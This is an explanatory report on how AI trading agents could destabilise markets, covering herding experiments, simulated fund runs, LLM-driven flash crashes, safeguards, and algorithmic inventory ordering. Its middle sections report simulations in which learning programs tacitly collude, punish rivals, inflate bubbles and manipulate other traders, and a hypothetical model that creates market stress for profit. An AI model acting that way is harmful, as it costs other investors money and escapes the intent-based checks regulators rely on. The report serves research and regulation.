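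The results were much the same when the prompt described the model as a professional trader trained to maximise its firm's profits. The LLMs started to follow the crowd once the prompt told them when doing so was the best choice. With that prompt, in the version with uncertain information, following the crowd was the best choice in 82% of decisions, and the LLMs did so in 47%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A real trading firm cannot give its agents this hint, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right.

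Changing the colours of the trading signals revealed a different weakness. Hansen and Lee originally used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, and explained this in the instructions, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, although nothing in the prompt told it when to. Claude 3.7 handled the change correctly. In a market made up of Claude 3.5 agents, every agent would have bought on bad news without copying the others.

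In conference slides about the paper, also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu points out that AI could either increase or reduce herding, and that either change could help or harm stability. For example, if a bank really is insolvent, depositors who follow others in withdrawing their money are right to do so, and their withdrawals expose the problem sooner.

Hansen and Lee's results are mildly reassuring about bubbles that grow because investors copy one another. But they provide little evidence about monoculture, which Hansen and Lee deliberately left out of their study. Each trader in the game received a separate signal, whereas thousands of agents reading a headline all receive the same one. If agents reliably act on their own information and all have the same information, they will all trade in the same direction.

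### A run on an investment fund

The ECB bulletin by Anand and colleagues summarises a simulated run on an investment fund. *Ex Machina*, the full study by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares LLMs with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning.

Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their share, which means taking their money out now, or stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay her, so each redemption uses up 1.25 of its assets. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

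(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy.

When *θ* = 0.6, each investor receives 1.2 if nobody redeems, which is more than the 1 from redeeming. But if the other 29 all redeem, an investor who stays receives only 0.79. Each investor should therefore do what the others do, and economic theory doesn't predict whether they will all stay or all redeem. The same is true for any *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77. Whatever the others do, an investor should redeem below that range and stay above it.

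A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, which researchers call *Q*. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × latest payoff

Anand and colleagues set the learning rate *α* at 0.1, so the latest payoff counts for a tenth of the new estimate. The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random to learn. The chance of a random pick falls during training, to about 37% after 100,000 rounds and less than 1% by the end, after 500,000.

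With the payoffs described so far, the Q-learning programs did fairly well. They all redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. This is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

The programs did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the fund pays investors who stay the full rate with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about that average should behave the same way. But the programs redeemed even when *θ* was well above 0.77.

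For example, suppose *θ* is 0.8 and nobody redeems. Staying then pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. If a program starts with the correct estimate of 1.6 and the fund defaults five times in a row, the estimate falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so it now looks better. Any given five rounds have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of all ending in default, but such a streak is almost certain over many thousands of rounds.

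The program then redeems and receives 1 each time, so it learns nothing about staying. It can correct its estimate only by staying at random as an experiment. If the other 29 investors are still in the fund, one success pays 2 and raises the estimate to about 1.05, enough for the program to stay again. But if they have all redeemed, one success pays only 1.31 and raises the estimate to about 0.98, still below the 1 it gets from redeeming. As more programs redeem, each has more difficulty learning that staying is better. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either.

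Further tests by Anand and colleagues support this explanation. When the fund still paid 0.75 after a default, the programs redeemed much less, even though the average payoff was the same. A lower learning rate delayed the run because each default had less effect on the programs' estimate.

The 30 programs learned separately but developed the same bad habit because they used the same learning method and were exposed to the same defaults. A regulator that checked only whether firms had the same supplier would miss this. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on which types of AI market participants use and how that AI was trained.

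It's less clear how often real trading systems would fail this way. The programs in the study are very simple, and each learns only from the result of the action it took. A real investor who leaves a fund can look up its later returns, and a program that used this information could correct its estimate without taking the risk again.

Anand and colleagues' LLM investors, by contrast, disagreed when the economy was neither weak nor strong, although all of them redeemed when it was weak and stayed invested when it was strong. Each investor was a separate call to the model DeepSeek R1, and all 30 calls used the same prompt. The possibility of default made almost no difference, because the model calculated average payoffs correctly.

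At *θ* = 0.55, an investor does better by staying if at most 13 of the other 29 redeem. The model usually calculated this threshold correctly, but the prompt didn't indicate how many others would redeem. In some calls, its reasoning assumed that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for the group, and the investor stayed. In other calls, it assumed that the other investors would redeem to be safe or were equally likely to stay or redeem, or it considered only the worst case, and the investor redeemed. The model's randomness setting was zero, but tiny numerical differences between calls still changed the answer.

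Each investor then received a slightly different private estimate of *θ* instead of the true figure. The investors now used the same rule, redeeming if their own estimate was below a certain threshold. When *θ* was 0.55, their differing estimates led 14 to stay and 16 to redeem. An LLM's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it gave an answer, but here the written reasons and the decisions changed together.

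AI traders that use the same model won't necessarily act alike. Identical LLMs can disagree when a problem has two equally good answers, which makes a run harder to predict but also less likely to include every trader. They are much less likely to disagree when they all see the same clearly bad news.

### How three LLMs reacted to bad news

Wang and Saxena tested how three recent and relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, responded to clearly bad news. Each model managed 300 shares in one company. The researchers showed it recent prices and its profit or loss so far, and asked whether it would buy, sell or hold. They ran 108 situations three times each, with price changes over the previous five minutes ranging from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. Half the situations included an unsourced headline reporting that US regulators were investigating the company's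 accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. This reaction fits the monoculture argument, except that the models came from three different companies.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its shares were worth 3% less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

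The researchers then used these answers to simulate an hour of trading in one share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, counted from its own starting time. They chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular open-source agent, took at least that long to decide. Each agent bought, sold or held with the probabilities the researchers had measured for its model in that situation. When an agent sold, it sold all its shares in one order. Other simulated traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above.

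Ten minutes into the hour, a false headline reached about 93% of the agents. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. Flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. The price usually recovered within minutes as other traders bought, but the agents had already sold at the bottom. With 400 agents, their owners ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares.

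The agents could also deepen a price fall caused by another trader's sale, even without false news, though the effect depended heavily on the model. Wang and Saxena simulated a large sale that on its own lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the flash crash of 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%, because these agents sold when they were losing money and so lowered it further. With 400 Gemini agents, it fell 10.8%. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices.

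### Why 400 agents do so much damage

The other traders in this market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells at a steady rate, the price falls until these purchases match the sales. The fall in dollars is therefore roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80.

| Who sells | Shares sold | Time | Shares per second | Fall by this rule | Fall in the simulation |
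|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moderate seller | 120,000 | 600 seconds | 200 | $2.50 | $2.60 |
| One large seller | 220,000 | 300 seconds | 733 | $9.20 | $9.20 |
| 400 agents after the headline | 112,000 | 240 seconds | 467 | $5.80 | $9.60 |

The rule works well for the single sellers but underestimates the falls caused by the agents. The agents hold 120,000 shares in total, of which about 112,000 belong to those that see the headline. If those agents all sell within one 240-second cycle, the rule predicts a fall of $5.80, but DeepSeek agents caused an average fall of $9.60. With 200 agents, the rule predicts a fall of only $2.90, which would not count as a flash crash, yet 92% of runs had one.

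One reason is that each agent sells 300 shares at once, whereas the single sellers sell small amounts steadily. The 400 agents place an average of about 1.6 orders per second. If their timing is random, five or more orders will arrive together in a few of the 240 seconds, before other traders can respond.

The other reason is that liquidity gets worse as the price becomes more volatile. In a calm market, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so an agent's order lowers it by 12 cents. After a volatile minute, the effect can be five times as large, so the same order lowers the price by 60 cents and five orders in the same second lower it by $3. These sudden drops come on top of the average fall of $5.80 and account for most of the gap.

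Wang and Saxena's other tests fit this explanation. With 200 agents, the market never crashed when liquidity was constant or when each agent split its sale into four orders spread over the cycle. With 400 agents, it still crashed in every run of both tests, as expected, because the average rate of selling is enough by itself to lower the price by more than 5%.

### Whether variety helps

Monoculture does not appear to be the whole problem, because mixing models did not always make the market much safer. Wang and Saxena tested an equal mix of the three models. After the false headline, 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92% of runs, the same rate as 200 DeepSeek agents. The mixture helped more when another trader's large sale started the crash. With 400 mixed agents, the price fell by 12.8% instead of 17.3%, partly because a third of the agents followed Luna and did not react to the fall.

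Giving agents different instructions helped more after the headline. The researchers told each agent to act for one of five kinds of investor, such as a retiree, a day trader or someone who buys shares and keeps them. Some of these agents held on to their shares, and 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, but 400 crashed it in every run. But the variety made the large sale more damaging among Luna agents, because those told to act as momentum traders sold when the price fell. Luna agents with the original instructions had not made the sale more damaging.

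Variety among AI traders helps if it makes some buy or hold when others sell. Regulators can't assume a market is safe just because its agents come from several suppliers.

### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards. The table gives the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Moderate seller | Large seller |
|---|---|---|---|
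| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt of the agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source needed for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, modelled on the US Limit Up-Limit Down rule, did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the false headline, because its price band follows the recent average price, which was also falling. For example, if the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit, 5% below that, is $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit.

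The automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within a minute by three times its normal one-minute variation. It was effective because it did not wait for an LLM's response. The market was so calm that two or three agents selling at about the same time could trigger the halt. In an ordinary hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. An operator could reduce these false alarms by setting a higher trigger, but that would give somewhat less protection.

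The hard limits stopped an agent from holding more than 300 shares and from trading once it had lost 3%. These limits prevented the agents from adding to the large seller's crash, but the market still crashed in 6% of the runs with the false headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

Many investors use a stop order, or stop-loss, which automatically sells their shares when they reach a loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% trading ban with a stop-loss at the same level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first agents' sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed the next ones past theirs. A stop-loss may protect one investor, but it creates a feedback loop when hundreds of investors have the same one. A limit that stops trading, which is what Knight needed for its program, works better here than one that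 sells.

Wang and Saxena tested the objection that stopping the agents could trap their owners in a falling share when bad news is true. They made the share's real value drop by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the price settled close to the new value.

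The crash caused by the large seller deepened to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240. With the automatic halt and hard limits, it stayed at about 9%. Safeguards that do not depend on LLMs will therefore probably matter more as LLMs get faster.

### How far the results apply to real markets

Wang and Saxena's paper is a preprint, and its market is invented. In that market, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as one might expect for a thinly traded company. The agents also have to hold a lot of the company's shares. With 300 agents, enough for every run to crash, they own $9 million of one company between them. This is possible for a small company popular with users of AI agents, but it would be unusual.

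Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. When Wang and Saxena made the market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash it every time. They note that this would be about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood. However, each of those accounts would need to have about $30,000 in the same company, and all the agents would have to respond to the headline as the simulated ones did. If the number of agents needed kept rising in proportion to depth, crashing a market 100 times as deep as the original would take about 30,000 agents with a total of $900 million in one company.

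The results also depend on the assumed timing. In the main simulation, every agent decides within four minutes of the headline. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Varied timing therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't remove the danger. Real agents could be more spread out, since some check the news once a day, or less spread out if a news alert triggers them all at once.

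The agents in the simulation could not look for more information. Many real agents can search the web, which could change how they respond. The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes, including the fake Emulex press release of 2000 and the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. All three models sold in response to the press release. But Luna almost always held in response to the tweet and to a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. A Luna agent that could search might have found the denial.

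The test with the tweet also shows that testing a model on past events can make it look safer than it is. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named President Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently recognised a famous hoax from its training data. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A bank that tests an agent on well-known crashes may also be testing whether the agent remembers them.

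The exact percentages therefore mean little outside this simulation, but agents that sell everything on the same news within a few minutes could plausibly crash a thinly traded share, even if they came from different suppliers. The evidence that they could crash the whole market is much weaker. To do that, they would have to control far more money or set off selling by other programs.

Project Logos, at the Bank for International Settlements, is meant to find out how AI agents behave when they trade with one another, especially whether they herd and worsen a fall in prices. Its results would be most useful if they showed how much money the agents must have before this happens, and whether it still happens when they have different instructions, can check the news, and trade alongside people and conventional programs.

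## AI traders that learn to collude or manipulate

A trading program can harm a market without making a mistake. If several firms train programs to maximise profit, the programs may learn to compete less, which economists call tacit collusion if the competitors never communicate. The programs may also learn to move prices at other investors' expense. The evidence that AI systems learn either behaviour in financial markets comes from simulations, which grew out of research on ordinary product prices.

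### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set the prices of competing products. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices and received its profit. It stored both prices from the previous round but had no other information about the market. The programs learned much like those in the ECB's simulated fund, except that their estimates also counted likely profits in later rounds. A program could therefore learn that a price cut that raises profit now leads to lower profits later.

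The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means the firms compete fully, and 100% means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of learning settings, the two programs reached 70–90%. The average gain in the main experiment was 85%. A perfect cartel in this market earns about 51% more than competing firms do, so that average means about 44% more profit. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

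High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting a rival is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both programs had been charging 1.78 for a product that costs 1 to make. A cut to 1.58 raises that program's profit by about 10% in that round. In the next round both charge about 1.55, and each earns about a fifth less than before the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut was unprofitable once the later losses were counted.

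Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to the other's price cuts. The same happened when the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs' calculations. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

### Informed traders who hold back

Speculators can collude by trading less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which speculators know an asset's value before anyone else does. When one speculator buys on good news, the price rises for the others.

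For example, suppose the market values an asset at £100 and two speculators know it is worth £106. Every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by £1, and everyone pays the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 2,000 | 2,000 | £104 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Both hold back | 1,500 | 1,500 | £103 | £4,500 | £4,500 |
| Only B holds back | 2,250 | 1,500 | £103.75 | £5,063 | £3,375 |

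Both do better by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other doesn't.

In the simulation, two Q-learning programs acted as the speculators. They traded a new asset each round, alongside a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and long-term investors who ignored the news. Each program received the asset's value and the previous asset's value and price, but not the other program's orders.

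When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish cheating, which they could detect from the price. For example, a price of £103.75 for an asset worth £106 shows that a trader cheated by buying more than 1,500 shares. The programs traded cautiously after a round in which the price had responded only moderately to the news, but aggressively for a while after a strong response.

The programs learned to collude by trial and error. Early in training, while the other program still acts mostly at random, large orders look most profitable. Once both programs place large orders, profits fall, and the programs lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through occasional random experiments, they then find that smaller orders earn more after a moderate price response. Smaller orders also lead to more moderate responses, so the habit reinforces itself. After a strong response,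 large orders are still the best choice, and they serve as the punishment.

When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still kept their orders small because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose both speculators buy 2,000 shares and the random traders buy 4,000. The price goes to £108 and each speculator loses £4,000. With orders of 1,500, each would have lost only £1,500. A program that loses money on large orders through bad luck stops placing them, which is the hot stove effect seen in the ECB study. A program that has good luck with large orders keeps placing them, and its estimate of their profit gradually falls to the right level. Because both programs have this bias, they both place smaller orders and earn more.

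Dou and colleagues call collusion by punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion by shared bias "artificial stupidity". Goldstein, one of the three researchers, reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that the programs colluded when random trading was low or high, but not at levels in between.

Either way, prices became less accurate and the market became less liquid. In the example, the price reflects two-thirds of the news when the speculators compete and only half when they hold back. This harm is gradual and would not crash a market by itself, but it could deepen a crash that had another cause.

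Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning programs that acted as market makers for clients who might be better informed. The programs learned to charge enough to cover their losses to well-informed clients, but also added a mark-up above the competitive price. The mark-up shrank when more programs competed. Dou and colleagues point out that these programs kept no record of past conditions, so they could not have punished a rival. Their mark-up is therefore closer to artificial stupidity than to collusion enforced by punishment. It would also affect more people, because everyone who trades with a market maker pays it.

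### Programs that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later working paper by the same three researchers, gives the speculators the ability to plan. A basic Q-learning program only reacts to past results, while a planning program also predicts how its trades will affect later prices. The market in the paper also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every wrong price. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience that October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

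The scheme makes money only if feedback investors buy after the price rises. Suppose speculators buy 10,000 shares and push the price from £100 to £110, paying £105 on average. If nobody else trades, selling the shares pushes the price back down to £100, so the speculators also receive £105 on average and gain nothing. If feedback investors see the rise and buy enough to add another £6, the speculators can sell as the price falls from £116 to £106, for an average of £111, and make £60,000. The feedback investors are left with shares that cost them up to £116, and the price will fall further if they react to the drop by selling.

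This is harder to coordinate than holding back. At £116 every speculator wants to sell before the others, and if each expects the others to sell early, the bubble may never grow. It is also difficult to punish a speculator who spoils the plan before a large bubble has formed. The programs still learned to do it without communicating, using a more complex version of the price triggers in the earlier study. In Goldstein's illustration, they start from a real rise in an asset's value, push the price well above that value, then sell together. They can also drive a price too low.

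Dou reports that the programs settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. The researchers chose how much feedback trading to include in the simulated market, so the result is little evidence of how often these conditions occur in real markets. But feedback trading does happen there. In 1987, portfolio insurers traded this way, and some institutions sold ahead of them.

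AI traders might also be manipulated. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that LLM agents in a simulated market expected recent price changes to continue, which would lead them to buy after a rise. But like many human investors, the agents also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. That habit works against feedback trading, so it is unclear how easily planning programs could exploit these agents.

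### A model that profits from stress

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested in its April 2025 report on AI that models might learn that they make more profit in stressed markets and then act to make stress more likely. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* quotes the passage.

A model could learn that market stress is profitable, because market makers can charge more when prices are volatile and a fund that has bet on a fall gains from one. Learning to cause stress is harder. A model trained only on past prices can't discover how its own orders affect prices, because recorded prices don't react to them. It would have to train in a simulator where its orders move prices, or experiment in a live market. An LLM might need neither, since its training text includes many descriptions of market manipulation.

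The model would then have to make more money from the stress than it spent causing it. As in the bubble example, moving a price earns nothing unless other traders follow or the firm holds something else that gains, such as an option that pays out if shares fall. Limits on the firm's positions and losses would restrict how far it could move prices.

A market-making program can also simply stop quoting prices. If it learns that withdrawing when traders are nervous lets it charge more a minute later, it might withdraw more often, leaving fewer buyers just when others need to sell. To outsiders, this would look like ordinary caution. During the flash crash of 2010, for example, many firms' programs withdrew because of safety rules that people had written.

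The committee's scenario is still hypothetical. The planning study gives some support to one step, since its programs learned to create price swings for profit, but there is no documented case of a trading model doing this in a real market.

### From the simulation to a real market

Training can take a long time. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and Dou and colleagues' needed between 20 million and 50 billion. With markets open six and a half hours a day and one round a second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds a second, 20 million would take less than one trading day and 50 billion would take eight and a half years.

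Firms can avoid this wait by training programs in simulators, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But what a program learns with one partner may not work with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Programs that two banks trained separately would therefore probably not collude by punishment at first, though they might learn to. A learning bias would carry over more easily, because it does not depend on the opponent.

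Newer AI may also need less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents a task like Calvano's, which involved pricing products rather than trading shares. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

The simulated markets are also unusually easy to learn in. The rules never change, the main experiments have only two speculators, and each speculator knows exactly what the asset is worth. Real traders disagree about what a company is worth and may never find out who was right, so a price is much weaker evidence that a rival has cheated. In the simulations, collusion declined as speculators were added, and a popular share has far more than two informed traders. Collusion seems more plausible in a thinly traded bond or a small currency, where a few firms do most of the trading.

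Goldstein is less worried about this gap. He argues that laboratory results for AI agents are credible for real markets because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory, and so would not behave differently there as people might. But a program that behaves identically in both places may still get different results, because the real market has more competitors and noisier prices. His assumption that AI agents do not know when they are being tested may also be wrong for LLMs, since Gemini apparently recognised the 2013 hoax tweet when researchers tested it.

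The learning bias is also a weak explanation of lasting collusion because a firm whose program has it earns less than it could. In the table above, a speculator that notices the other is holding back can raise its profit from £4,500 to £5,063. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise badly, and they would not call this outcome collusion, since no threat of punishment sustains it. Better learning methods can also remove the bias. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing programs competed much harder when they also worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not charged. Collusion sustained by punishment is more likely to last because neither firm can gain by competing harder on its own.

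Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. He has a point about ordinary usage, and the distinction matters in court. But investors who trade at a less accurate price are worse off whatever the cause is called.

Evidence from real markets is scarce. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues mention that Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning in an order type that the SEC has approved, but that system adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade and does not decide what to buy. The closest field evidence is from German petrol stations. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from price patterns, and they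 could not see whether the software learned or followed fixed rules.

### What trading records could show

Regulators have better data than academics. US authorities can trace orders in shares to individual customers, and firms in the EU must record which algorithm was responsible for a trade. With such records, an investigator could look for the pattern seen in the simulations, in which a few firms trade less on news than would serve each one's own interest, all turn aggressive after an unusually strong price move, and then gradually ease off. The pattern would be especially strong evidence of collusion if it began soon after the firms adopted learning programs and weakened when a new competitor arrived.

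If the learning bias caused the collusion, there would be no punishments to detect. A firm that trades less aggressively because of the bias looks just like one that is careful about risk.

Trading data can reveal signs of collusion, but investigators may need other evidence too, as a case from the 1990s shows. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that market makers on Nasdaq, who could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths for many popular shares. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Soon after newspapers reported the finding in 1994, the gap narrowed sharply for several of the largest shares. The pattern was enough to start an investigation, but the US Justice Department also relied on recorded telephone calls in which traders put pressure on colleagues who broke the convention. If trading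 programs learned the same convention by themselves, investigators would have no such calls to use as evidence.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it for collusion in a replica of its market. Investigators could force one program to deviate from the suspected collusion and see whether the others punish it, which nobody can do with human suspects. Firms would have to keep old versions, because a program that is still learning may have changed by the time investigators ask for it.

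### Laws that depend on intent

Holding back is probably legal if nobody has agreed to do it. Investors generally have no duty to trade on what they know, and US competition law requires an agreement to establish collusion. Dou and colleagues therefore see a gap in the law, because the programs cause much of the harm of a cartel without the communication that investigators look for.

Creating a bubble and selling into it is closer to manipulation, but US law usually requires proof of the trader's state of mind. The main anti-fraud rule for securities covers people who mean to deceive or manipulate, and many courts also accept recklessness. Spoofing, which Sarao admitted, means placing an order that the trader intends to cancel.

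Intent to manipulate can still be proved when a trading program follows fixed rules, because people write the rules. In 2014 the trading firm Athena Capital Research paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had used a program to push closing prices in its favour during the last seconds of trading. Employees called the program "Gravy" and discussed its purpose in e-mails. If a program had found the same strategy by itself, the e-mails might show only that its makers told it to maximise profit.

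The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is easier to apply to a learned strategy because regulators can fine a firm for trades that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, without proving intent. Criminal prosecution still generally requires intent. A large honest order also moves the price, so a rule based on effects may catch innocent firms. The regulation therefore allows a defence for legitimate trades that follow accepted market practice. A firm that can't explain why its model made a trade would have trouble using that defence.

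Gizmodo asks whether managers can be held responsible for manipulation by a model they do not understand. Under a rule that requires intent, they might well escape liability the first time. Once they had learned of the manipulation from their own monitoring or a regulator, escaping liability would be much harder, because continuing to run the model would look reckless. This would favor managers who never monitor their models, unless regulators also require firms to test how the models affect prices.

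## Automated ordering and buying that leaves a firm with too much stock

A firm whose software orders too many chairs may need months to sell them and pays for storage in the meantime, whereas shares bought by mistake can usually be sold the same day, even if at a heavy loss. But goods arrive slowly, so managers often have weeks to notice the mistake and cancel some orders. In the best-documented cases, the software mostly followed fixed rules or simple statistics. The main exception is the US property company Zillow, which in 2021 relied on a machine-learning model to price thousands of homes that it then bought.

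### From sales data to an order

Many replenishment programs use an order-up-to rule, also known as a base-stock policy. The program sets a target for stock, adds up what the firm has and what is already on its way, subtracts anything it owes to waiting customers, and orders the difference. A common formula for the target is

*μL* + *zσ*√*L*

where *μ* is average weekly sales, *σ* is how much sales typically vary from week to week, and *L* is the number of weeks the stock has to last. The first part covers expected sales. The second is a safety margin, and a higher *z* makes running out less likely.

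*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of LLM agents as buyers, includes a simple buying program that follows this rule. Its forecast is 20 sales a week, with a typical variation of 4. Stock has to last four weeks, three for shipping and one until the next order. With *z* at 1.67, which gives about a 95% chance of not running out, the target is 93 items, made up of 80 for expected sales and 13 as a safety margin. If the firm has 30 in the warehouse and 45 on the way, the program orders 18.

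The rule's orders are only as accurate as its estimates. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a similar rule that an LLM can override. According to the paper, an override might be needed because the rule assumes that suppliers will deliver when they promise to, gives old sales as much weight as recent ones, and cannot detect a lost shipment or a lasting change in demand.

A firm can use a learned model to forecast demand and keep the rest of its ordering rule unchanged, or it can let an LLM agent decide how much to order. The agent can go wrong in more ways, because it may also miscount stock that has been ordered but not yet delivered.

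### Three ways to order too much

The simplest cause is bad data, which can leave a firm with too much stock even if the forecast is perfect. If 500 lamps sit in the warehouse because nobody can match them to a record, the program counts none of them and orders 500 more.

The second cause is a forecast that treats a temporary rise in sales as lasting. Suppose a shop that normally sells 20 chairs a week sells 60 in one hot week, and its program forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last ten weeks. The forecast rises from 20 to 24. The program aims to hold four weeks of stock, so its target rises by 16 chairs. It therefore orders 76 chairs, 60 to replace those sold and 16 for extra demand that may never come. If it based the forecast on the latest week alone, it would order 220.

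Ten weeks later, the hot week drops out of the average and the program orders 16 fewer chairs than usual. That correction comes soon enough for toilet paper, which sells all year, but garden chairs sell mostly in summer, which may be over by then.

The third cause is delay. If weekly sales fall from 30 to 20 and the firm has four weeks of orders on the way, about 40 unwanted items will arrive even if it notices the fall immediately. With a six-month delay, about 260 will arrive. Delay can also lead buyers to repeat orders. A buyer who is 40 items short and forgets what is on its way may order 40 again each week until the first delivery arrives, and end up with 160.

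### The bullwhip effect

These errors grow as they pass from one firm to the next, because a supplier sees a shop's orders but not its sales. In the chair example, customers bought 60 chairs in the hot week, but the wholesaler received an order for 76. If the wholesaler uses the same kind of forecast, it will order even more from the factory. This growth in the swings in orders is called the bullwhip effect.

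In 2000, Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how large it must be for a shop that averages its last *p* weeks of sales. Each week the program replaces what it sold and adjusts its target by *L*/*p* times the difference between the newest week in the average and the one that drops out. The order is therefore

(1 + *L*/*p*) × newest week's sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales in the week that drops out

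If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is at least

1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

times the variance of sales. It is a lower bound because the safety margin may also swing if the program keeps re-estimating it. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, uses a slightly different approach and gets an equality.

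| Weeks in the average, with *L* = 4 | Order after the hot week | Variance of orders compared with sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 2.12 times |
| 4 | 100 | 5 times |
| 1 | 220 | 41 times |

If each of three stages uses only a ten-week average of the orders it receives, the bound is 2.12³, or about 9.5. The square root of that gives the typical swing in orders, which is about three times the swing in sales. If all three stages had data on customers' purchases, the bound would fall to about 6.3, so sharing data reduces the problem but does not remove it.

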